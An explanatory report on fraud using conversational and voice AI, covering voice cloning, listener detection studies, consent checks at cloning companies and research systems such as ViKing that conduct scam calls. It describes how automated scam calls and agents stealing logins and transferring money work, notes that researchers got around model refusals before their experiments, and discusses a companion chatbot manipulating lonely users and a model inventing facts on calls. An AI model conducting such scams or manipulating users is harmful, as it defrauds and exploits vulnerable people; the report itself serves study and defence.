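# Fraud and the exploitation of vulnerable people with conversational and voice AI

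## What conversational and voice AI is and how scams work

Conversational AI is software that talks with people in text or speech. Businesses use it to answer customers, and many people talk to it for help or company. Criminals use it for the persuasive conversation that fraud depends on, and some chatbots exploit their own users. Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-enabled scams in 2025, according to a Senate committee figure cited in Retirement Living's *Senate hearing exposes growing threat of AI-assisted fraud targeting seniors*.

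In one such case, in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a 64-year-old Navy veteran in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man said he had her adult daughter, and then she heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing and apologising. She followed the caller's instructions for five hours (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*) and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she phoned her daughter and found her safe at work (Leib, 2026, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*). Police were still investigating when both articles appeared, and Leib's article, for ABC News, called the use of AI "suspected". The witness list for a July hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), describes her as the victim of an AI-enabled scam.

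If the voice was synthetic, software produced the crying and a man did the rest. Software can now write and translate messages, imitate a relative from a short recording, and hold the whole telephone conversation. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) quotes Group-IB, a cybersecurity company that examined a criminal phishing kit with a calling module meant to replace human callers altogether. According to Group-IB, a language model does all the talking in those calls, using the synthetic voice of an invented bank employee.

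Vishing, short for voice phishing, is a phone call meant to trick someone into giving up information or money. An automated scam call is a vishing call in which software conducts the conversation instead of a person. Del Mastro's call was vishing but not automated, because a man conducted it.

### The software

A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce the next piece of text. Because an answer naturally follows a question and a reply naturally follows a message, a system that continues text well can also converse. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests. In use, the model works from the text it receives, which normally includes standing instructions from whoever set up the product and the conversation so far. The same model can translate a message, draft a letter in a lawyer's style and keep up a flirtation. OpenAI,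 the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *Scam operations* (2025) that most of scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT were simple tasks such as translation.

Speech-to-text software turns speech into written words. On a phone call, it also has to detect when the speaker has finished, because replying too early interrupts the speaker and replying too late sounds mechanical. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues ran into both problems when they built an automated calling system in Lisbon and tested it on volunteers who played employees of a fictitious company (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024).

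Text-to-speech software reads written words aloud in a synthetic voice. More realistic speech takes longer to produce, and this step was among the slowest in the Lisbon system. A voice chatbot of this design transcribes what the person says, passes the transcript to the language model and speaks the model's reply, repeating these steps until someone hangs up. Some newer voice models take in sound and produce sound directly. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave recordings or transcripts of scam calls to 4,100 US adults and found that the best synthetic voices persuaded about as well as human ones. The participants were judging calls made to somebody else, which is easier to do calmly than answering one. Heiding and colleagues think the main risk at present comes from the low cost of automation, not from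 superhuman persuasion.

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce synthetic speech that sounds like them. The recording can be as short as three seconds, in tests by the security company McAfee that Arshad cites. Many frauds don't need a clone. The invented bank employee needs only a pleasant voice that nobody recognises, and the Lisbon system used ready-made voices throughout. Cloning matters when the criminal poses as someone the victim knows, which *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026) treats as a separate type of fraud. In the earliest case known to Ferraro, a lawyer who advises on AI and security, a Pennsylvania attorney nearly wired $9,000 in bail money in February 2020 because he believed he had heard his son's voice. He stopped when his real son telephoned. Four years later, an employee of a British engineering firm sent $25.6 million in fifteen transfers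 after a video call with a fake chief financial officer and other fake colleagues.

### Contact, emotion, payment

Most scams follow the same course, whatever story the criminal tells. The criminal makes contact, stirs up a strong emotion, and asks for payment while the emotion lasts. OpenAI's threat reports, which describe misuse the company has found and stopped, call these stages the ping, the zing and the sting.

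The names "ping", "zing" and "sting" come from OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025), an account of a fake-job scam that probably ran from Cambodia. For the ping, the scammers texted apparently random British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. They offered high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts, at more than $5 per like, when some sellers charge under $10 for a thousand. People who replied moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. For the zing, the mentor mixed talk of tasks with encouragement about earnings and bonuses. For the sting, the mentor told recruits to put in their own money to unlock larger rewards. In one message, the scammers asked for £20 worth of cryptocurrency, sent to an unnamed merchant.

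Scammers can use fear as well as greed. OpenAI's later reports widen the zing to include panic and romantic attraction, and the sting to include valuable information as well as money. The stages can also overlap, as when a first message about an unpaid fine both makes contact and frightens the target. Del Mastro went through all the stages in a single morning, but they take weeks in a romance-baiting scam, in which the criminal builds affection or friendship before steering the victim into a fake investment.

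People who have lost money to fraud may be targeted again. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that advertised fake law firms to these victims, promised to recover their losses, and drafted messages in the style of an attorney. It told some targets to pay a 15% "service fee" before they could receive the money.

Little of this is new, and OpenAI found that most of the networks it banned in 2025 had added AI to existing methods. How much of a scam is automated depends on its type. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which draws on interviews from late 2024 and 2025, found that romance-baiting scammers routinely used language models to polish tone, translate and draft replies from the chat history. There were reports of models automating the opening stage, but none of software running a whole scam. A phone call that lasts minutes is easier to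 automate fully than a courtship that lasts weeks, and by September 2026 Group-IB was describing calls with no human caller.

Much of the evidence for this pattern comes from OpenAI's reports. OpenAI sees what scammers type into its own products, but it mostly does not see what the victims did next or what the same gang did with another company's model.

### Three routes to harm

Fraud with conversational or voice AI can involve four parties. The provider is the company that makes a model or voice service available. The deployer is whoever builds a product or operation on it, whether honest or criminal. The user is the person who types or speaks to the AI, and the victim is the person harmed. The same person may fill more than one of these roles, depending on how the harm happens.

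| Route | Provider | Deployer | User | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI on an outsider | A model or voice company | The criminal | The criminal | Someone with no connection to the product |
| A deployer builds a chatbot to exploit its users | A model company, often unaware | A criminal or a dishonest business | The person who chats | The person who chats |
| An ordinary product exploits its users | The company that sells the product, or its supplier | The company that sells the product | The customer | The customer |

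Scams that use AI on people outside the AI service are the best documented. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or near Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run dating personas, fake investment experts and bogus police officers. Its targets had not agreed to any terms with OpenAI. They were on WhatsApp and Telegram, so a warning in ChatGPT would have reached only the scammers. OpenAI, which began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, could ban accounts and share what it knew. The person using ChatGPT may also be a victim. Some accounts in this network were used to record workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, but OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances.

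Voice cloning also harms the person whose voice or face the criminal copies. David Amron, a doctor who testified at the same hearing as Del Mastro, told senators that scammers had combined his YouTube footage with AI-generated versions of his voice and likeness to advertise a "miracle" treatment.

The operation that OpenAI named "Date Bait" is a clear example of a chatbot built to exploit its users. Its organisers, very probably in Cambodia, bought social media adverts for a high-end dating and escort service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram, where the organisers used both human operators and automated replies to draw him into a series of ever larger payments. The organisers reached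 OpenAI's model partly through its API, which lets a customer's own software send text to a model and receive the reply. The men were therefore dealing with OpenAI only indirectly, and had no reason to know whose model they were talking to.

Date Bait's staff also used ChatGPT to write and translate Telegram messages to outsiders, so a single operation can take both routes. OpenAI estimates that Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It based this estimate mainly on what the scammers typed and could not check it.

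An ordinary product can exploit its customers even when no criminal is involved. Suppose a company earns more the longer people talk to its companion chatbot, and trains the chatbot to keep them talking. The chatbot may come to discourage a lonely user from leaving, or press a confused one to buy an upgrade, without anyone at the company having decided that it should. Lawmakers have begun to treat this as a problem separate from fraud. *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, lists "deceptive chatbot practices" alongside AI-powered scams among the problems his bills address. Kelly and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wrote to OpenAI, Meta, X and other companies to ask how they keep their products safe for older adults. A provider can close a scammer's account, but to fix this problem the company would have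 to change its own product, possibly the part that makes the money.

### Opponents, safeguards and tests

Security specialists call a problem adversarial when it involves an opponent who adapts to the defences. Fraud is adversarial, unlike an ordinary error such as a chatbot giving customers the wrong opening hours, which nobody tries to bring back once engineers have corrected it. OpenAI found that large scam centres usually respond to a ban by starting again with some of their behaviour changed. When WhatsApp closed one network's "investment groups", the operators told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. The phishing kit that Group-IB examined keeps moving to new web addresses, and Amron found that new versions of the fake adverts appeared as platforms took the old ones down. A defence that stops nine attempts in ten this month may therefore do worse next month, even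 if the defence hasn't changed.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and ban accounts. Some safeguards are weak. Arshad notes that four of the six voice-cloning products Consumer Reports assessed in 2025 only made users tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. Even when a model refuses, the user may go elsewhere. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Models also fulfil some harmful requests, as when the fake law firms used OpenAI's models to forge a bar association membership card.

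A fixed safety test is a set of harmful requests, chosen before release, that testers give a model to see whether it refuses. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of those requests that the model fulfils, so lower is better. The fake law firms and fake employers most often asked ChatGPT to translate, and a request to translate a friendly message is not harmful on its face.

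## How voices are cloned and how well listeners can tell

Voice cloning software takes the words from typed text and the sound of the voice from a recording, which it reduces to a list of numbers describing the speaker. The list reflects pitch, timbre and accent, although no single number stands for any one of them, and it should stay much the same whatever the speaker says. TitaNet, one program that makes such lists, uses 192 numbers for each voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used it to compare 220 speakers and find, for each one, the other speaker with the most similar voice.

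A speech model then generates audio that fits both the text and the numbers. Its developers train it on transcribed recordings of many people, adjusting it until its output comes close to the real recordings. NaturalSpeech 2, an example in *When voices can be cloned*, was trained on 44,000 hours of speech. After training on that scale, a model can imitate people whose voices were not in its training data. Some newer models don't need a separate list of numbers. They turn sound into a sequence of coded fragments and predict the next fragment, much as a large language model predicts the next piece of text. Given a few seconds of someone's speech, they continue in the same voice.

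A related technique, voice conversion, starts from speech instead of text. It keeps the speaker's words but changes the voice, fast enough for live conversation, so a criminal can talk normally while the victim hears someone else's voice. In September 2025 the security company NCC Group judged that the tools were available to people with "even limited technical and financial means". Senator Maggie Hassan quoted that judgement in letters from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) to four voice-cloning companies.

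### How much audio a clone needs

Older methods adjust a model to one speaker, which takes a long recording. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, 2026) still used one to copy four well-known newsreaders, with at least an hour of clean speech for each. A model that already covers thousands of voices needs much less. In 2024 Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025) made their clones from about four minutes of speech per person. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (*Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, 2025) used one to two minutes, and Barrington and colleagues used each speaker's answers to just two prompts. The last three teams all used ElevenLabs, a commercial service.

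The shortest figure, McAfee's claim that three seconds is enough, is also the oldest. It dates from 2023, and Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) still repeated it. The length of recording needed fell sharply when the method changed, not steadily from year to year, and since then it has depended mostly on how good a copy the maker wants. Three seconds may be enough for a rough likeness, and a voicemail greeting or a short video clip contains more than that.

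### Telling a clone from a person

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of all 220 of their speakers. They then played 300 listeners one clip at a time, with half the clips real and half cloned. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have scored 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

Listeners tested by Lavan and colleagues were even worse at telling the difference. Fifty British listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real recordings to be human. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every clip, which took away clues that listeners might otherwise use. They also tested generic synthetic voices, designed from scratch instead of copied from a person. Listeners judged only about 40% of those to be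 human, so copying a real person seems to make a synthetic voice more convincing.

Listeners did better in other experiments. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that people classified voices significantly better than chance. Gohsen and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier studies and found that a large proportion put accuracy between 60% and 80%, although a few reported scores well below chance. Accuracy depends a good deal on the software used to make the fake. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online guessing game with fakes from 138 systems. Players caught about 75% of the fakes from one older family of systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a criminal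 to use.

Müller and Choong also compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning.) The better fakes in the 2026 game may instead have made players second-guess themselves more, because the other recordings people hear affect how they judge a real one. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. One group heard them among generic synthetic voices and judged 81% to be human, while the other heard them among clones and judged only 62% to be human. Under either explanation, a parent who has learned to doubt every frightened call may doubt a real one.

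Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote four openings for scam calls, about a bank problem, a tax problem, a lottery and a prize, each lasting ten to fifteen seconds. Two hired men and two stock voices from the company PlayHT read them in calm and urgent tones. Twenty-two American listeners heard all 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time.

Bhatti and colleagues overstate the result when they describe that score as worse than guessing. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers always counted as a mistake, so 50% is not a fair benchmark. Their measure of sensitivity is a better guide because it shows how well listeners could tell human and synthetic voices apart, regardless of any general leaning towards one answer, and it was about zero. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight synthetic clips, and "AI" was the most common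 for five of the eight human ones. The experiment used only four voices, so another pair of actors or different software might have given a different result.

Listeners said they took pauses and "um" as signs of a real person, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into every script, so these clues could not separate real voices from artificial ones. Some listeners thought a clear, smooth voice must be artificial and so rejected real people. Nine of the 22 had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes, and they misjudged 9.6 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. The scripted hesitations may explain why stock voices did so much better here than the generic voices in Lavan's experiments, which read sentences about a rainbow without hesitating.

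### Recognising a particular person

A voice can sound human without sounding like anyone the listener knows, but a scammer faking a kidnapping needs a voice that a parent will accept as their child's. Barrington and colleagues tested whether voices passed as the same person separately from whether they sounded human. They played pairs of clips, each clip with different words, to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI.

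| What the pair contained | How often the median listener answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and that person's clone | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |

So listeners usually accepted the clones as the people they copied, though less often than they accepted real recordings of those people. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes more generally that a voice can sound convincingly like someone without having come from that person. It also cites experiments with cloned voices in which a difference in accent affected listeners' decisions about identity.

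Barrington's listeners had just heard the real voice but did not know the speaker, whereas a mother has years of memory to draw on but no fresh recording to compare. The evidence on whether knowing a voice helps listeners detect a clone is thin and contradictory. López-Jareño and colleagues played real and cloned voices of Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners, who were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy rose from about 50% for unfamiliar voices to about 80% for familiar ones. Gohsen and colleagues describe another experiment in which listeners who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time. None of these studies tested parents with a clone of their own child's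 voice.

Barrington and colleagues also did not reproduce the conditions of a scam call. A traditional phone line cuts off sound above about 3,400 hertz, while the files they played could hold frequencies several times higher. The person who answers the phone may therefore not hear flaws in the higher frequencies of a synthetic voice. Sobbing changes a voice's pitch and breathing and leaves few clear words, so the listener has less of the familiar voice to check. The caller also tells the listener who is crying before the sobbing starts. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that prior information and audio quality can both affect what listeners conclude.

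The effect of fear on listeners' judgment is harder to study. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 listeners a simple memory task while they judged the newsreaders' voices, and found that it did not generally make them less accurate. But holding one item in mind is much less distracting than hearing a threat to a child. Most participants in these experiments also knew that some voices were synthetic and were listening for them. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be less attentive and easier to fool in ordinary life.

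The researchers suggest asking the caller open-ended questions to keep the conversation going, because listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 people, the median score was 76.7% on unscripted speech and 56.7% on scripted speech. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of scripting. The tactic also fails if the supposed kidnapper refuses to put the daughter back on the line.

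### The Del Mastro call

Deborah Del Mastro answered a call of this difficult kind in May 2026. According to Retirement Living, the caller said he belonged to a Mexican drug cartel. She recounted on Good Morning America that he told her there was "someone here that you need to talk to" and put on a voice she took for her daughter Sarah's. She wired $5,400 before she reached the real Sarah at work. On July 29 she told the Senate Special Committee on Aging, "I call this the worst day of my life," according to WZMQ 19 News' *Senators Warn of Scammers Using AI to Exploit People, Older Americans* (2026).

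Del Mastro's recognition of the voice is good evidence of what she heard, but much weaker evidence that it was a clone. Criminals staged fake kidnappings before voice cloning existed, using an accomplice or a recording for the crying. Even calm listeners in Barrington's experiment sometimes mistook two similar-sounding strangers for one person. Those strangers' voices were close matches, which a random accomplice's would not be, but a terrified parent on the phone is also a less careful judge.

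Selection also affects which calls get reported. Suppose a gang plays the same recording of a sobbing young woman to every parent who answers. Most hear a stranger, or have no daughter, and hang up without reporting the call. If one parent in a hundred hears her own child, she will pay, and she will sincerely tell the police that it was her daughter's voice.

Cloning is still a plausible explanation in Del Mastro's case, because it is cheap and needs little audio, but the public evidence does not confirm it. Good Morning America's *Mom says she lost $5K in scam with daughter's voice* (2026) wrote that she "alleges" the use of AI, while the Senate witness list called the scam AI-enabled. Jennifer DeStefano received a similar call, in which supposed kidnappers demanded $50,000 in cash, and Courthouse News likewise described the voice as an AI-generated clone without qualification. Hassan's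 letters mention a New York man who went to prison for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said that he had used AI to copy their relatives' voices, but a fraud conviction does not by itself establish how he produced them.

Better proof that a voice was cloned is sometimes available. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. The recording survived, and the magician who had made it with ElevenLabs for $150 came forward. Private calls are rarely recorded, and without a recording, investigators would need a confession or a voice company's records showing that somebody had cloned that particular person's voice.

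This uncertainty also affects the statistics. Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-related scams in 2025, according to the FBI's internet crime report, which relies on victims' complaints. Some of those victims may have heard a cloned voice without realizing it, and others may have mistaken a human impersonator for AI. Del Mastro would have lost the same $5,400 either way, and an earlier call to Sarah would have exposed either trick. The difference matters more to lawmakers, because stricter rules for voice-cloning companies cannot stop scams that use a human accomplice instead.

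### Consent checks

A company that sells voice cloning can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. All except Descript and Resemble AI accepted the user's own statement that the speaker had agreed. Most of the six also did little to find out who their customers were. According to NBC News' *AI can steal your voice*, making a clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four.

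In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Resemble AI's chief executive, Ahmed (2024), listed among the company's safeguards a consent line that customers had to record in the voice they wanted to clone. A year later, Consumer Reports easily got around the company's requirement to record live, according to NBC News. Descript's requirement for a specific spoken statement of consent was the only one of the six checks that held up reasonably well. Consumer Reports called for all companies, at a minimum, to confirm the speaker's consent by technical means and to identify their customers.

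In April 2026, thirteen months after that assessment, Hassan was still pressing the industry on the same points in letters to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED. She did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing, but asked how each company verified consent and how many unauthorised clones it had caught before and after its software generated them. Outsiders could use those counts to judge whether the checks work. ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including a block on cloning celebrities and public figures, and automated and human reviews for violations. The other three did not immediately respond, and none of the four appears to have published its answers since.

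A block on famous voices would not have protected Sarah, who is not a public figure. Reviewers might notice a script in which someone sobs and begs her mother for help, but a scam like the one Del Mastro described takes only a few seconds of audio, and the money can be gone the same day. Ordinary people therefore depend on the check a company makes before it produces the clone.

Even a strict consent check covers only the companies that adopt it. Barrington and colleagues make the same point about hidden markers in synthetic speech, which would send scammers to services that leave them out. Criminals can also download a speech model for free and run it privately, so no company can ask whose voice it is. Müller and Choong found that the most common type of model among these free downloads was also among the hardest to detect, with listeners catching 65.9% of its fakes.

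## How an AI system conducts a scam call

The best-documented system for making automated scam calls is ViKing, which Figueiredo and colleagues built in Lisbon from ordinary commercial services.

### One turn of the conversation

Suppose the person who answers asks which company is calling. Speech-to-text software transcribes the question as the person speaks. The system adds the transcript to a record of the call so far and sends the whole record to the language model, along with instructions about who the caller is supposed to be and what the call is for. The model keeps no memory between replies, so without the record its second answer might contradict its first.

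The language model generates its reply a piece at a time, and ViKing sent each word to the text-to-speech software as soon as the word was complete. Speech therefore began playing over the phone while the model was still generating the rest of the sentence. When the reply had finished playing, the system began listening again. The model also determined when to hang up, either after obtaining the information or when the person was clearly not going to give it.

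Nothing in this process checks whether a reply is true. When one person asked whether the caller knew the name of the chief executive it was trying to reach, the model made up a name and a history of meetings, and the person ended the call. In another call, the software introduced itself by the name of the person it was calling. Sometimes it read out a placeholder, asking to speak to "insert CEO's name here". Such mistakes were rare, and most of the improvised answers fitted the conversation.

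### Delay and interruption

People in conversation usually leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between turns. ViKing's average delay was 2.1 seconds or less in three-quarters of its calls, and the line was silent during the delay. About 75% of the people it called noticed delays, though some only rarely. One said that the voice sounded human enough but the cadence gave it away.

Each step adds to the delay, including the wait to be sure that the other person has finished. People can judge this from grammar, intonation and meaning, and often start preparing an answer before the other speaker stops. ViKing relied heavily on silence to detect the end of a turn, and because its makers had tuned it for speed, it sometimes responded to a short pause. Several people complained that it cut them off, including one who had gone quiet to look something up.

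ViKing also handled interruptions from the other person badly, because it stopped listening while its own reply was playing. In about half the calls, its replies averaged more than 15 seconds. Someone who said "hang on" near the start of such a reply would have had to wait for it to finish.

ViKing also had trouble with passwords and long numbers. People spelled or read them out in short bursts, and ViKing often mistook the first pause for the end of the answer and had to ask again. This happened in only 45 of 720 calls, but attempts to get a password failed significantly more often in those calls.

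### Models that work directly in sound

Speech-to-speech models, which skip the written transcript, can reply sooner because fewer programs have to run in sequence. They also keep information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice, so they can respond differently to a cheerful "fine" and a furious one. They can put a laugh or a sigh into their own replies.

Some of these models are full duplex, meaning they process incoming sound while speaking. They can therefore stop when someone interrupts, or murmur "mm-hm" while the other person talks, which one of the people ViKing called had suggested as an improvement. Heiding and colleagues included a full-duplex model from the Llama family among the voices they tested in 2026, but none of their participants spoke to a model, so the experiment could not measure how well the models took turns.

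A speech-to-speech model still has to distinguish a pause from an ending, and it can still mishear.

### The ViKing experiment

Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played a secretary at an invented company, Innovatech Solutions, and had a page of company details to refer to. ViKing then phoned each person three times. Two calls were harmless, with ViKing posing as a courier in one and a possible business partner in the other. In the remaining call, it tried to get one of three secrets: the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's username and password, or the secretary's social security number. The order of the calls was random, and nobody told the participants that the callers were software.

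In an early trial, the language model refused when the researchers openly instructed it to deceive people, so they had to get around its safeguards before running the experiment.

The researchers ran the experiment with four groups of 60 people, giving each group a stronger warning than the last.

| What the group heard beforehand | People who disclosed the secret | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 | 77% |
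| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| Innovatech has already suffered attacks by phone, and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 | 33% |

In total, 124 people (52%) disclosed the secret. The figures for the two middle groups come from the paper's breakdown of failed attempts. Naming the kinds of information to protect seems to have helped more than a general reminder to be careful. The last warning made little further difference, and a gap of three people between groups of this size could easily be chance.

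The type of secret mattered too. Over the whole experiment, 49 of 80 people gave out the chief executive's number, 40 of 80 the social security number and 35 of 80 the login details. In the group with no warning, 18 of the 20 people asked for the phone number gave it. The caller posed as the head of a partner company with urgent business, and secretaries normally put such callers through.

About a quarter of the participants refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off by offering to pass the matter to a colleague or asking for an email, and the software then hung up. Those 48 did not have to work out whether the caller was genuine or human.

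Successful calls averaged 92 seconds, while the averages in the paper imply about 127 seconds for failed ones. The researchers suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice something wrong. But the length of a call could equally be a result of how the person responds, since handing over a password at once ends the call quickly and objecting prolongs it.

### Credible, realistic or recognisably artificial

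The paper's introduction reports that 68% of participants found the calls realistic, but in the results section, 68% is the share who rated the caller's credibility as neutral or better. Only 46% rated it above neutral. The figure for realism was 63%, which combines the 42.5% who found the calls comparable to ordinary phone conversations with the 20% who thought them better.

When the researchers revealed that the calls were automated and asked participants about it, 82% said they had recognised the caller as AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of these answers may reflect hindsight, since people who have just learned something tend to feel they knew it all along.

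If those answers are accurate, however, about 43 people did not recognise the AI early on. Even if all 43 gave up the secret, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed it must have said that they spotted the AI within a few exchanges. Some may have spotted it only in a later call, after disclosing the secret. Even so, getting the information seems to depend only partly on sounding human. Companies use automated voices for genuine calls, so a person who knows that the caller is a machine may still believe that it is calling for the IT department.

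People who found the voice more realistic were more likely to disclose the secret, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the strongest predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive they found the caller.

### Why 52% is not a real-world success rate

The secrets in the ViKing experiment had no real value, so participants did not risk their own identity, savings or jobs by giving away the social security number or the chief executive's number. They were told to play a helpful employee and had to complete three calls to be paid. They may therefore have simply seen answering the question as the task.

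The figure also leaves out people a real scammer would never reach. Of the 1,099 people who began the study, 781 left before submitting any answers, most of them apparently because they had opened several studies at once. The researchers also excluded 20 people who let an answering machine take a call, whereas a criminal who dials at random has to count every unanswered call as a failure. Everyone in the study had agreed in advance to take part in research involving deception and had English as a first language, and 95% considered themselves at least competent with technology.

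These features probably make 52% too high an estimate for cold calls, but others work in the opposite direction. The participants sat calmly in front of a screen and knew they were in a study. ViKing did not threaten them with arrest or tell them that a relative was in danger, and it had almost no information about them beyond a name. A criminal with a victim's address and recent transactions could do better. The experiment did not measure the size of any of these effects, so nobody can correct the figure for them.

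Comparisons within the experiment are more reliable, because all four groups worked under the same artificial conditions. The drop from 77% to 33% is good evidence that warnings can help, at least when people hear them minutes before the call. But the researchers ran the groups one after another rather than assigning people at random, so some of the difference may come from who happened to sign up at the time. They also had no human callers for comparison, which would have required staff to make hundreds of calls, so the results don't show whether ViKing was better or worse at this than a person.

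The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because ViKing used a language model released in late 2023 and had the delays and mistakes of an early system. *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) is a conference paper on the same work, so the two papers count as one trial.

### Carrying out the theft

ViKing collected information but did not carry out the theft itself. Another early experiment tested whether software could do both. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can converse in speech, to a web browser, which let it talk to a victim and operate a website during the same call.

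In a bank scam, for example, the AI system, called an agent, has to get the victim's username and password, enter them on the bank's website, ask for the security code that the bank sends to the victim, and then fill in and submit a transfer. The researchers used real websites and confirmed that the money had moved. They ran each of five scams five times.

| Scam | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 of 5 |
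| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 of 5 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 of 5 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 of 5 |
| Posing as a tax official to obtain a gift card | 1 of 5 |

In total, the agent succeeded in 9 of 25 runs, or 36%. With so few runs, the differences in success rate between the scams mean little. The successful bank transfer took 26 actions on the website and just over three minutes. The agent failed at several steps, including filling in the amount, and retried them until they worked.

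In many of the scams, transcription errors caused most of the failures. In the Gmail scam, for example, the agent got a username or password wrong but carried out the other steps correctly. ViKing, which was built differently, had also had trouble with spelled-out passwords. The bank website's complicated pages caused mistakes even when the transcription was correct.

The main gap in the experiment, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it did not test persuasion. A researcher played a gullible victim who handed over whatever the agent asked for, so the 36% is the success rate once the victim has already been convinced. Multiplying it by ViKing's 52% would not give a meaningful estimate of how often a complete automated scam would succeed, because the two experiments used different software and different tasks, and neither involved a real victim.

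Like ViKing's model, GPT-4o sometimes refused to take part, declining to handle people's login details, and the researchers again got around the refusals. They expected later agents to do better as models improved and gained easier ways to use a browser. At the time, they believed criminals were not yet widely using software that could speak the scammer's part in a call, because the technology had not been good enough.

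### Evidence from 2026

Fully automated scam calls are clearly feasible, and criminals are very probably making some, but there is no good evidence that they are routine.

Bhatti and colleagues, reviewing the research in early 2026, treated the feasibility of AI scam calls as settled by ViKing and by ScamAgent, a later system that plans a scam over several turns of conversation. The large 2026 experiment by Heiding and colleagues tested newer voices on far more people. Overall compliance across five types of scam was 16.5%. Compliance was highest for the relative-in-distress scam, where up to 36% of participants said they would or might do what the caller asked. These figures come from survey answers, so they do not measure how often a live call would work.

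The best evidence of criminal use comes from products that criminals sell to one another. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes one called ATHR. The target receives an email that looks like a security alert from a company such as Google or Coinbase and contains a phone number. When the target calls, a person or an AI agent answers. The agent describes suspicious activity on the account, pretends to start a recovery process and asks for a six-digit verification code.

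This arrangement avoids some of the problems that held back earlier systems. ATHR collects passwords through fake login pages during the call, so the software does not have to transcribe a password as the target spells it out. The target also chooses to call and expects to reach a company's phone system, where an artificial voice would not seem out of place.

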